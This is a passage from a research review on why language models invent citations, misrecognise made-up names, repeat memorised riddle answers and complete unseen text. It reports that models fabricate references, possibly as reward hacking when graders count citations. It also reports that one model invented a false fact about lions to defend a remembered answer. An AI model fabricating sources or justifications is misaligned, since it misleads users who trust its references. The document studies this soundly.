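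A recurrent state is more likely to lose the difference permanently, as the dictionary tests on hybrid models suggested. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 150 million parameters to find a two-token phrase in a sequence and copy the three tokens after it. When the phrase appeared several times with different continuations, the purely recurrent model Mamba2 often gave none of them, while transformers and hybrids rarely failed in this way.

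### What would settle the question for large models

The evidence that the information is present but unused comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Gong found that removing the most important attention heads did less harm in larger models, which suggests that larger models spread the task over more of the network. The leading models are far larger, and outsiders can't inspect their internal activity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on the long logs, but outsiders can't tell from the answers alone whether the current state was present inside the models.

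A better test would use a large open-weight model, or a closed one with its developer's cooperation. Unlike the identical secret codes, the texts should contain many near-duplicates that can be told apart using the details in the question. One option is a file of hundreds of prescriptions, each with a different combination of patient, drug and dose. The researchers would rerun the questions the model gets wrong with more precise arithmetic. If the errors disappeared, rounding had erased the difference, as Barbero and colleagues' theorem would predict. If they remained, the researchers could test whether a probe can recover the right dose at each layer for patients and drugs that were not in its training examples.

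Even if a probe found the dose, the model might not be able to use it. To test that, the researchers could freeze all but the last few layers, train those layers on some of the files, and test the model on new ones without telling it which prescription is relevant. If it answered correctly, the frozen layers must already have been supplying enough information. If it failed, the information might still be there in a form that neither the probe nor the retrained layers could extract.

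## Why models invent citations

In the tests with near-duplicates, the right answer was in the model's context. A model that writes a reference from memory relies only on its weights, and outsiders usually can't see what data it was trained on. But they can look up whether a paper or court case exists and who wrote it. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of references this way, so invented citations are a good place to compare the four explanations.

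### Three kinds of false citation

A citation can be false in three ways. The work may not exist, like *Varghese*, the court case ChatGPT gave Schwartz. The work may exist, but the citation gets its title, author, year or page number wrong. Or every detail may be right, but the work doesn't support the claim.

In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude gave the law firm Latham & Watkins the wrong title and author for a real article. Dyos (2025), in *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source*, reports that the firm was defending Anthropic against a group of music publishers and had found the article to support the testimony of Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic. Ivana Dukanovic, one of the firm's lawyers, asked Claude to format the citation. Claude got the link, volume, page numbers and year right. The firm checked the citation manually but missed the wrong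 title and author. A lawyer for the publishers then accused Chen of citing an imagined report. Dukanovic told the court the error was "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority".

Both sides had a point. Anyone who follows the link will find the article, and anyone who searches for the title won't.

Researchers differ on which errors make a citation fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and counts it as real if it scores at least 80. A reference with the right title and year therefore passes even if all its authors are wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) excuses a wrong year or journal but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. These differences make fabrication rates hard to compare across studies.

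The research mostly leaves out citations of real works that don't support the claim they're cited for. Naboulsi planned to count them, but the language model that judged the citations never used that category. It seems very unlikely that tens of thousands of citations included none.

### The parts of one invented reference

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and gave its source as the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, pages 1 to 10.

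Niimi traced some parts of the invented citation to real publications. Chitturi and Raghunathan co-wrote one real paper, and "RFM and CLV" comes from the title of another, probably Fader, Hardie and Lee's 2005 paper "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis". The journal is also real, but the rest of the title and the numbers are invented. If the 2005 paper is the source, the invented title shares its first four words with the real one. A model writes one token at a time, so it can begin a real title and finish it with plausible words that aren't in the original.

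This looks like the blending that the similarity view predicts, but matching parts are weak evidence for it. There are so many marketing papers that a model making up a typical reference from scratch would also use surnames, phrases and journals found in real ones. The same problem affects Naser's finding that only 6% of the references that failed the check bore no resemblance to any indexed work, because almost any plausible title will resemble something in databases that large.

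A second example from Niimi is more convincing because its parts are so specific. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and six co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's team published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in that journal in 2020. The invented reference combines the earlier title with the later journal. Its subtitle may come from "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a well-known survey co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a member of Goodfellow's team.

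Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network in which neighbouring patterns merge, but only as an analogy. Nobody has examined GPT-4.1's internals to check whether the same thing happens there.

Invented references tend to change from one attempt to the next, like DeepSeek's guesses at Kalai's birthday, so most don't seem to be fixed false memories. Naser gave each model the same request three times. Of the references that a model produced only once, 29% matched a real work, compared with 89% of those it produced at least twice.

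### How often models get references wrong

Naser tested ten models from six companies, asking for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software then looked up 69,557 references in three databases: Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. At the cutoff of 80 points, between 11% and 57% of each model's references failed. A cutoff of 65 gives a very different picture, as these six models show:

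| Model | Failed at a cutoff of 80 | Failed at a cutoff of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower cutoff is a better guide to how many works don't exist, although Naser treats the higher one as the main result. A model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Using the lower cutoff reduces the rate for all ten models together from 42% to 17%.

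All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, with failure rates that Naser reports as 74% and 55%, respectively. Both are well above the overall rate of 42%, so they can't cover the same set of references as the overall rate, which makes the direction of the difference more trustworthy than its size.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range. They had 13 models generate 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science, and searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web. They counted a reference as invalid if no title they found was more than 90% similar. Between 14% and 95% of references were invalid, depending on the model. The range is so wide that an average would mostly reflect which models the researchers chose.

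Models with web search make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each. They compared nine details of each reference, such as the year and the journal, with publishers' records and other databases. The models got 84% of the details right, but only 51% of the references were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions, which accounted for 10.1% of the details. The models invented another 1.8% and took 1.0% from another work or another version of the same work.

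Search didn't make up for gaps in what the models had learned. The models got 93% of details right for highly cited papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new to be in the training data. Gemini still got 83% right on the new papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got 57% and 55%. When the author or year was wrong, the journal usually was too, which suggests that the model had sometimes described a different work (an intrusion) rather than invented one.

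Legal research tools that search a database of cases also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the tools' hallucination rate at 17% to 33%.

Many articles still quote older figures, such as Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were completely fabricated. Newer models aren't always better. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini improved on GPT-4o-mini at both cutoffs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5. None of these studies tested models as new as Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current rates for the best models are unknown.

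### Famous papers and obscure ones

Niimi also had GPT-4.1 list five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and looked up all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper that Niimi could find.

References were more accurate for papers with more citations. Niimi uses citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training data. Each reference scored 2 points if it was correct, 1 if it was partly wrong and 0 if it was invented. The average was 1.245 for papers above the median of 818 citations and 0.725 for the rest. This simple comparison exaggerates the effect because invented papers have no citations, and the averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented papers were in the lower group. If all 17 were, then 12 of the 49 papers in the upper group had completely correct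 references, compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the lower group.

A second analysis, which left out the invented papers, still found a strong correlation (0.75) between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and the reference's similarity to the real record.

According to Niimi, recall starts to improve at about 90 citations and becomes nearly word for word above 1,248. The upper threshold doesn't hold up, because 1,248 is just the lowest citation count among the papers that GPT-4.1 recalled almost perfectly, and the model made mistakes about much better-known papers. It credited "Switch Transformers" (3,143 citations) to Shazeer and four others, but Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer wrote it.

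Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than other details. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people often mentioning a paper's title and first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. This is plausible, but the method also favours titles, because Niimi matched references to real papers mainly by title. A reference with the right authors and the wrong title could have counted as invented.

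The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year that suits the topic. A simpler possibility is that it copied the year from the prompt, which included a sample entry dated 2023. All four errors that Niimi analyses in detail have that date, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

The Latham & Watkins citation had the opposite pattern, with the numbers right and the title and author wrong. If Dukanovic's request included the link, the model may have copied some details from its context and filled in the rest from its weights.

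Niimi's study covers one model, one field and 100 references, and GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself, so obscure work hardly features. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, avoided these problems by sampling 9,108 papers from eight disciplines at every level of citation. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year, and asked who wrote it. Their main measure is

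$$\text{error}=\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}$$

where $M$ is the number of authors the model named correctly, $H$ the number of wrong names it gave and $U$ the number of real authors it missed. If a paper has four authors and the model names three of them and one stranger, the error is 2/5, or 40%.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error rate fell as citations increased in every discipline. These rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would volunteer false names, because the prompt required a list of authors and gave the models no way to decline.

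The effect of citations on recall doesn't necessarily support the capacity view. Guo and Li's theorem predicts that a model short of memory will accept some nonexistent works as real. But Zhong and colleagues searched two open collections of training text and found almost no mention of the least cited papers. A model may therefore fail to recall their authors because it never read about them, which more memory wouldn't fix.

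A multiple-choice version of the test complicates this. GPT-4o had to pick the right authors from four teams in the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has mostly stored the authors' names but can't retrieve them. It may instead have inferred the answer from the paper's subject, as someone who had never heard of the paper could by spotting the name of an expert in that subject. That would explain how it could choose correctly for papers that hardly appear in training text, and why it did worse, though still far better than chance, when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author.

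Zhong and colleagues also found a familiarity signal in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The models' internal activity just before they answered predicted how often a paper had been cited, and they made more errors when this activity indicated an obscure paper. The models had no way to decline, so they could hardly have acted on this signal, although the monitoring view would attribute the false names to their failure to do so.

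### What training and prompts change

The incentive view predicts that post-training makes invented citations more common. Naboulsi tested this in a pre-registered study that compared three open models at four stages of training. It used 900 questions about law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones and a third works that don't exist.

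The table shows how often the models cited anything and how the odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation compare with the base model's.

| Training stage | Answers with a citation: Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of fabrication relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 19% | 5% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 67% | 55% | 10.0 |
| Preference training | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17.1 |
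| Final release | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17.0 |

For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% at the base stage to 56.7% in the final release. The base rate is low mainly because base models seldom cite anything. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Training on preferences or rewards comes later, so it can't be the main cause. The sample answers may have taught the models to supply sources whether or not they could recall any.

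Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, and when Naboulsi added three more models, the rise was slightly steeper for well-known works. Naboulsi had predicted that it would rise most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it.

The clearest result came from changing the prompt rather than the weights. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the share of post-trained models' answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. Part of the difference arises because an answer counted as fabricated if even one citation was false, so answers with more citations had more chances to fail. In the original three base models, the request for citations reduced the share from 9% to 0.8%, but in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B,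 it raised the share from 48% to 72%.

Naser's control condition is further evidence that asking for references matters. When the prompts raised the same topics without doing so, the ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers. In Naboulsi's study, telling models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading rewards guesses, but a model that has simply learned to do what users ask would produce them too. It will supply two citations when asked for two, even if it can recall only one. Naboulsi acknowledges that telling these explanations apart would require changing the reward during training.

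Naboulsi showed that a grader that doesn't check whether cited works exist could reward fabrication. A simple model that scored answers by the number and appearance of their citations rated the final release above the base model 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, it favored neither by much, so the scores depended mainly on the number of citations and little on how plausible they looked.

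The absolute rates are less certain than the differences. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge most of the citations. In a sample checked by hand, 12 of the 60 citations that this model had labeled fabricated were real. Naboulsi did all the hand-checking alone.

To look for a sign inside Tülu 3 8B that a citation was false, the study also trained a probe on the model's activity while it wrote citations. Given a random fabricated citation and a random real one, from questions not used in training, the probe identified the fabricated one 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The first result seems to support the monitoring view, but the probe may only have detected what invented references look like. Naser trained a classifier on only the text of references, using features such as the number of authors and the year,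 and it identified the fabricated one in 88% of such pairs.

The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Post-training and the request determine whether the model supplies a reference, and how often the work appeared in its training data largely determines whether the details are right. Similar works can then supply some of the wrong details, as in the Goodfellow reference. Limited memory alone can't explain why the same weights produce twice as many answers with fabrications after a change of prompt, and incentives alone can't explain why, under the same prompt, a model names authors far more accurately for famous papers than for obscure ones.

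### False references in papers and court filings

The largest estimate for published research comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some titles are untraceable for ordinary reasons, such as gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured the share of untraceable titles before language models came into wide use and attributed the later increase to the models. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four archives in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. In August, invented references made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central, and 1.9% in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

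Invented references were usually scattered among real ones, as one would expect if researchers accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references remained. The real researchers named in invented references also tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits the evidence that models draw on names that appear often in their training data.

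*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The studies cover different sets of papers, but the numbers probably differ mainly because Topaz and colleagues counted references they had identified as false, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total. Both studies found that the problem is growing. In Topaz and colleagues' study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

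Smaller counts show the same trend. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

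Automated counts can also miss many fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 surveys of AI research and found 13 fabricated references in four of them. Nine of the 13 were in surveys from which the software in the first version of the audit had extracted no references.

The best count of hallucinations in court filings is a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that no judge noticed or wrote about.

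New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, though delays in recording cases may also contribute. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives 2,102, so Charlotin has probably added about 230 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

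A *Texas Lawyer* article that Robert cites suggests that subtler errors may be replacing invented cases. If these errors include citing real cases for something that isn't in them, judges will find those citations harder to catch than invented ones, because a search for the case name will find a real case.

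## Mistaking new names, puzzles and texts for ones seen in training

Models can invent false items, such as citations, but they may also mistake something new from a user, such as a name, riddle or paragraph, for something in their training data. This kind of false recognition is harder to measure than the kind that word lists produce, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data. Researchers therefore make up names, alter famous riddles, or use the few models whose training data is public.

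### Made-up people

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, started with 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia in the year to October 2026. For each person, they made up to four comparison names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one that was unrelated. They asked three models whether each name belonged to a specific real person the model recognised, and told the models not to guess.

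| Model | Recognised famous names | Claimed to know unrelated made-up names | Claimed to know names with a famous surname | Linked one-edit variants to the famous person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 11.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 9.3% | 79.2% |

Gemini and GPT answer "yes" to made-up names much more often than Claude does, almost entirely because they have a lower threshold for saying "yes". The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of 3.1 for Claude, 3.1 for Gemini and 3.2 for GPT, so all three distinguish famous names from made-up ones about equally well. Bias is 0.1 for Claude, −0.7 for Gemini and −0.6 for GPT, where a negative value indicates a tendency to answer "yes". This tendency makes a "yes" much less reliable when most names are obscure. If one in ten names on a list belonged to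 a celebrity and the rest were made up, 67% of Claude's "yes" answers would be right, compared with 43% of GPT's and 36% of Gemini's.

Some of these false alarms may be correct recognitions. Wang and Song rejected a comparison name only if it belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry had at least ten links to Wikipedia and similar sites. A minor footballer could easily have fewer, and a model that recognized the name from training would be correct.

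All three models claimed to know fewer of the names with a famous surname than of the unrelated names. The similarity view predicts the opposite, because a name that shares half its letters with a celebrity's should seem more familiar. Perhaps an ordinary-sounding name resembles the names of many real people, and this matters more than resembling one celebrity's name.

Fame also doesn't explain why models confuse two real people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that models got wrong. The paper attributes the errors to more specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an institution. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that a model can name Eric Clapton because of his record label even when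 another clue rules him out.

Whether a model hallucinates also depends on how the question is worded. Wang and Song asked directly whether the model knew the name, but many real questions assume that the person or thing exists. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities derived from real ones. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases, and even leading models often failed to abstain, especially when the question assumed that the thing existed.

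### Names with one letter changed

The last column of the table shows that Claude linked 66% of the one-edit variants to the famous person, and the other models linked even more. Whether this is an error depends on what the user meant. Suppose a million people ask about a celebrity and 1% misspell the name in the same way, while a hundred people ask about someone who really has the misspelled name. Then 99% of the people who type the misspelling mean the celebrity, so it is sensible to answer about the celebrity. In a payroll file or a set of medical records, almost everyone is a private individual, so the name is much more likely to be that of a private individual than a misspelling of the celebrity's.

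Wang and Song's prompt also had a separate field for reporting that a name resembled a famous one. A model could note the resemblance there without identifying the two people as the same, so the 66% shouldn't be read as a rate of false memory. A false memory occurs only if the model attributes the celebrity's life to someone else despite the different spelling.

Wang and Song ran a second experiment to test whether models do this. They put the same names into short texts about ordinary people and asked for each person's occupation, age bracket and country, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. When the text contradicted the celebrity's real details, no model gave the celebrity's details. When the text gave no details, Claude and Gemini correctly answered that they couldn't tell, but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's details in about 1% of the cases that used a one-edit variant.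 A model can evidently detect that a name is close to a famous one without mixing up the two people.

GPT did much worse when the name exactly matched a celebrity's, supplying the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, and the model classed her occupation as entertainment. Of these answers, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so the model's memory was accurate. Its mistake was in source monitoring, because it presented information from its weights as information from the text. The rate of these mistakes rose from 17% to 26% when the prompt said inaccurate annotators would be removed, and to 29% when it said specific answers would earn a bonus.

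### The cowboy who left on Monday

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. How is that possible? The traditional answer is that his horse is named Friday.

If the cowboy instead rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. But the two riddles are near-duplicates, so a model that has read the original many times may still answer that the horse is named Friday.

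Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 look-alikes of this kind, each with a literal answer. They gave the originals and the look-alikes to nine models, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the look-alikes. In 91% of their errors on the look-alikes, the models treated a literal question as a trick question.

The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking for the rest word for word. The table shows how many riddles each model completed almost exactly, alongside its accuracy, with people's results in the last row.

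| | Originals completed almost exactly | Originals answered correctly | Look-alikes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
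| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |
| People | – | 51% | 81% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that had memorised the fewest riddles did best on the look-alikes. A finer analysis, which accounted for differences between models and between riddles, found a similar pattern. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the look-alike were 24% lower. A model that would otherwise solve a look-alike half the time would then solve it 43% of the time.

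This is good evidence that memory of the original causes some of the errors. Word-for-word memory can't explain all of them, since Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle almost exactly and still got half the look-alikes wrong. But it paraphrased many of the originals closely, so remembering the gist may be enough to cause an error.

A model may make this kind of mistake without remembering a particular riddle. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which one detail makes the usual advice wrong. For example, people normally walk to a place nearby, but they have to drive to a car wash because the car needs to be there. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. Their training data probably included thousands of ordinary sentences about walking short distances, which would make walking a likely answer even if no single text resembled the question.

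### Are people really better at this?

People showed the opposite pattern from the models, solving about half the originals and four fifths of the look-alikes. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their reasoning to the problem more flexibly than the models do.

People may have given the old answers less often because they didn't know the original riddles. The 100 participants seem to have known few of them, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from people who reported having seen the riddle before. Someone who has never heard the original cowboy riddle can't mistake the new version for it. A fairer comparison would test people who know the originals by heart. Some of them would presumably give the old answer too.

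The look-alikes are also worded strangely. "How is that possible?" suggests a puzzle, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the obvious answer is wrong. But the people given the same wording mostly answered correctly, so it can't explain all the models' errors. The scoring was also lenient and accepted clever answers if they were logically valid. For example, a model could say that the horse was named after a day and still get full marks, as long as the cowboy left on Monday.

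### Does reasoning help?

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without extended reasoning on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. They call it phantom recall when a model confidently repeats a memorised solution that no longer fits the puzzle.

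| Developer | Reasoning model | Right | Comparison model | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 60% | GPT-4o | 30% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% |

The reasoning model in each pair did better but still missed at least 40% of the puzzles. The paired models differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 puzzles that Claude Sonnet 4 missed, and missed 37 that Claude Sonnet 4 solved. All six models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may do much better.

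In one of the puzzles, three ants start on the corners of a triangle. In the original version, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along an edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which is 2 of the 2³ = 8 combinations of directions, so the probability of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and never collide. The right answer is 0, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

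One of them explained that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction". Reading it that way is much like correcting a misspelled name, and the wording is so odd that many people would also suspect a misprint. The puzzle is therefore weak evidence of false recall.

A puzzle about lions is a better example because it contains no misprint for the model to correct. In the usual version, a prisoner must choose between a fire, a group of killers and lions that haven't eaten for three years, and the lions are the safe choice because they are dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the three years to three days. One model still chose the lions, explaining that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. It kept the remembered answer and made up a false claim about lions to support it.

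### Completing a passage that was never there

A common test of whether a model has seen a longer text is to give it the first half and check whether it produces the second half word for word. A long passage is too hard to guess exactly, so an exact match seems to prove that the text was in the training data.

Completing a passage verbatim doesn't prove that a model saw it in training, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

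The researchers checked a random sample of these surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one still in the data. Deleting only exact matches leaves copies with one changed word, and several such copies can be enough for a model to reconstruct a version it never read. This resembles the SLEEP list, where the neighbours of a missing item were also enough to produce it. When Liu and colleagues used their strictest filter, which removed text that shared as few as five tokens in a row with a passage, the share of completed passages fell to about 1%. Those that remained were mostly easy to predict, such as a list of Roman numerals.

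Liu and colleagues also made existing models recite a text of about 1,000 characters after training them only on damaged copies of it. In one method, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different positions each time. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the original exactly.

This model was arguably trained on the whole text, though never in one piece, so the question "Was this text in the training data?" doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. An exact completion of a long, unpredictable passage is strong evidence that the model trained on that passage or close variants of it, but it can't show which.

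### How faint the trace of an ordinary sentence is

A model cannot recite most of the texts it was trained on, but training on a text might still lower the model's loss on it. Loss is the penalty used in training, and it is low when the model predicts a text well. Researchers have tried for years to use loss to detect training data.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured this trace in OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families with public training data. A searchable index shows how many times any sentence appears in that data. Nik Khah compared sentences from the middle of six novels with sentences that never appear in the data, most of which were made by changing one word of a real sentence.

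The test asks how often a random training sentence has a lower loss than a random comparison sentence, where 50% is chance. For the smallest OLMo-2 model, with one billion parameters, the overall figure was 60%. It didn't rise with the number of copies:

| Copies in the training data | Training sentence had the lower loss |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 66% |
| 10–99 | 59% |
| 100–999 | 57% |
| Famous lines (median of about 1,200) | 83% |

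The slight fall across the first three rows is within the margin of error. The last row is based on only twelve lines, from sources such as *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. It also can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of whatever else makes a line famous.

Even the 60% is probably due partly to good writing. When Nik Khah compared each sentence directly with its own altered version, the original had the lower loss in more than 90% of pairs. This is a poor test of memory, because the difference was about as large for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. For example, Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and the altered version had "rather a week". Austen's phrase will have a lower loss for a model trained on plenty of English, even if her work wasn't in the training data.

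To remove this effect, Nik Khah gave the same sentence to an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size and checked whether the model that had seen it more often in training predicted it better. In the models with about seven billion parameters, the correlation was −0.08 (−1 would be a perfect relationship), so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. The study covers only literary prose and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest OLMo-2 model showed some signs of a stronger effect of exposure, so the leading models may remember more.

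The trace that training leaves is easier to find across many documents. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated one stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with some of the documents swapped, which gave them two models whose training differed only in those documents. When they compared the two models, 13 matched pairs of documents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection. Judgements about a single document remained unreliable, and a chatbot answering a user's question about its training has no second model to compare itself with.

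### What "I have read this" is worth

When a model tells a user it has read a text, it could be relying on a trace like this or on general knowledge of which texts are famous. The closest evidence, which comes from names, suggests the second explanation.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how many of 36 models could state a specific, correct fact about each of several thousand people, tools and other named things. They then asked models which of two names they recognised better. The combined rankings correlated strongly with the measured recognition (0.83). Each model's own ranking correlated with how widely known a name was among all the models (about 0.6), but not with how well that model had done on the names it knew (about 0). The second correlation may be low partly because leaving out the names a model didn't know reduces the variation. Rankings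 from three different developers' models also agreed closely with one another (0.90), as one would expect if they all reflected the same public fame.

Models almost never chose a made-up name over a familiar one. This is consistent with Wang and Song's test, in which two models classified 14% to 20% of made-up names as known, because choosing between two names doesn't depend on a threshold for calling a name known. With a d′ of 3.1, a made-up name should be chosen over a famous one less than 2% of the time.

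For texts, the comparable number is far lower. If a model had only the signal implied by the 60% from Nik Khah's test, its d′ would be about 0.36. With a neutral threshold, it would answer "yes" when asked if it had seen a sentence in training for 57% of the sentences that were there and 43% of those that weren't. For a user who thought the chance was 50% before asking, a "yes" would raise it only to 57%, and a "no" would lower it to 43%. Larger models may have a stronger signal, but nothing in Li and Shi's results suggests that they would use it when asked.

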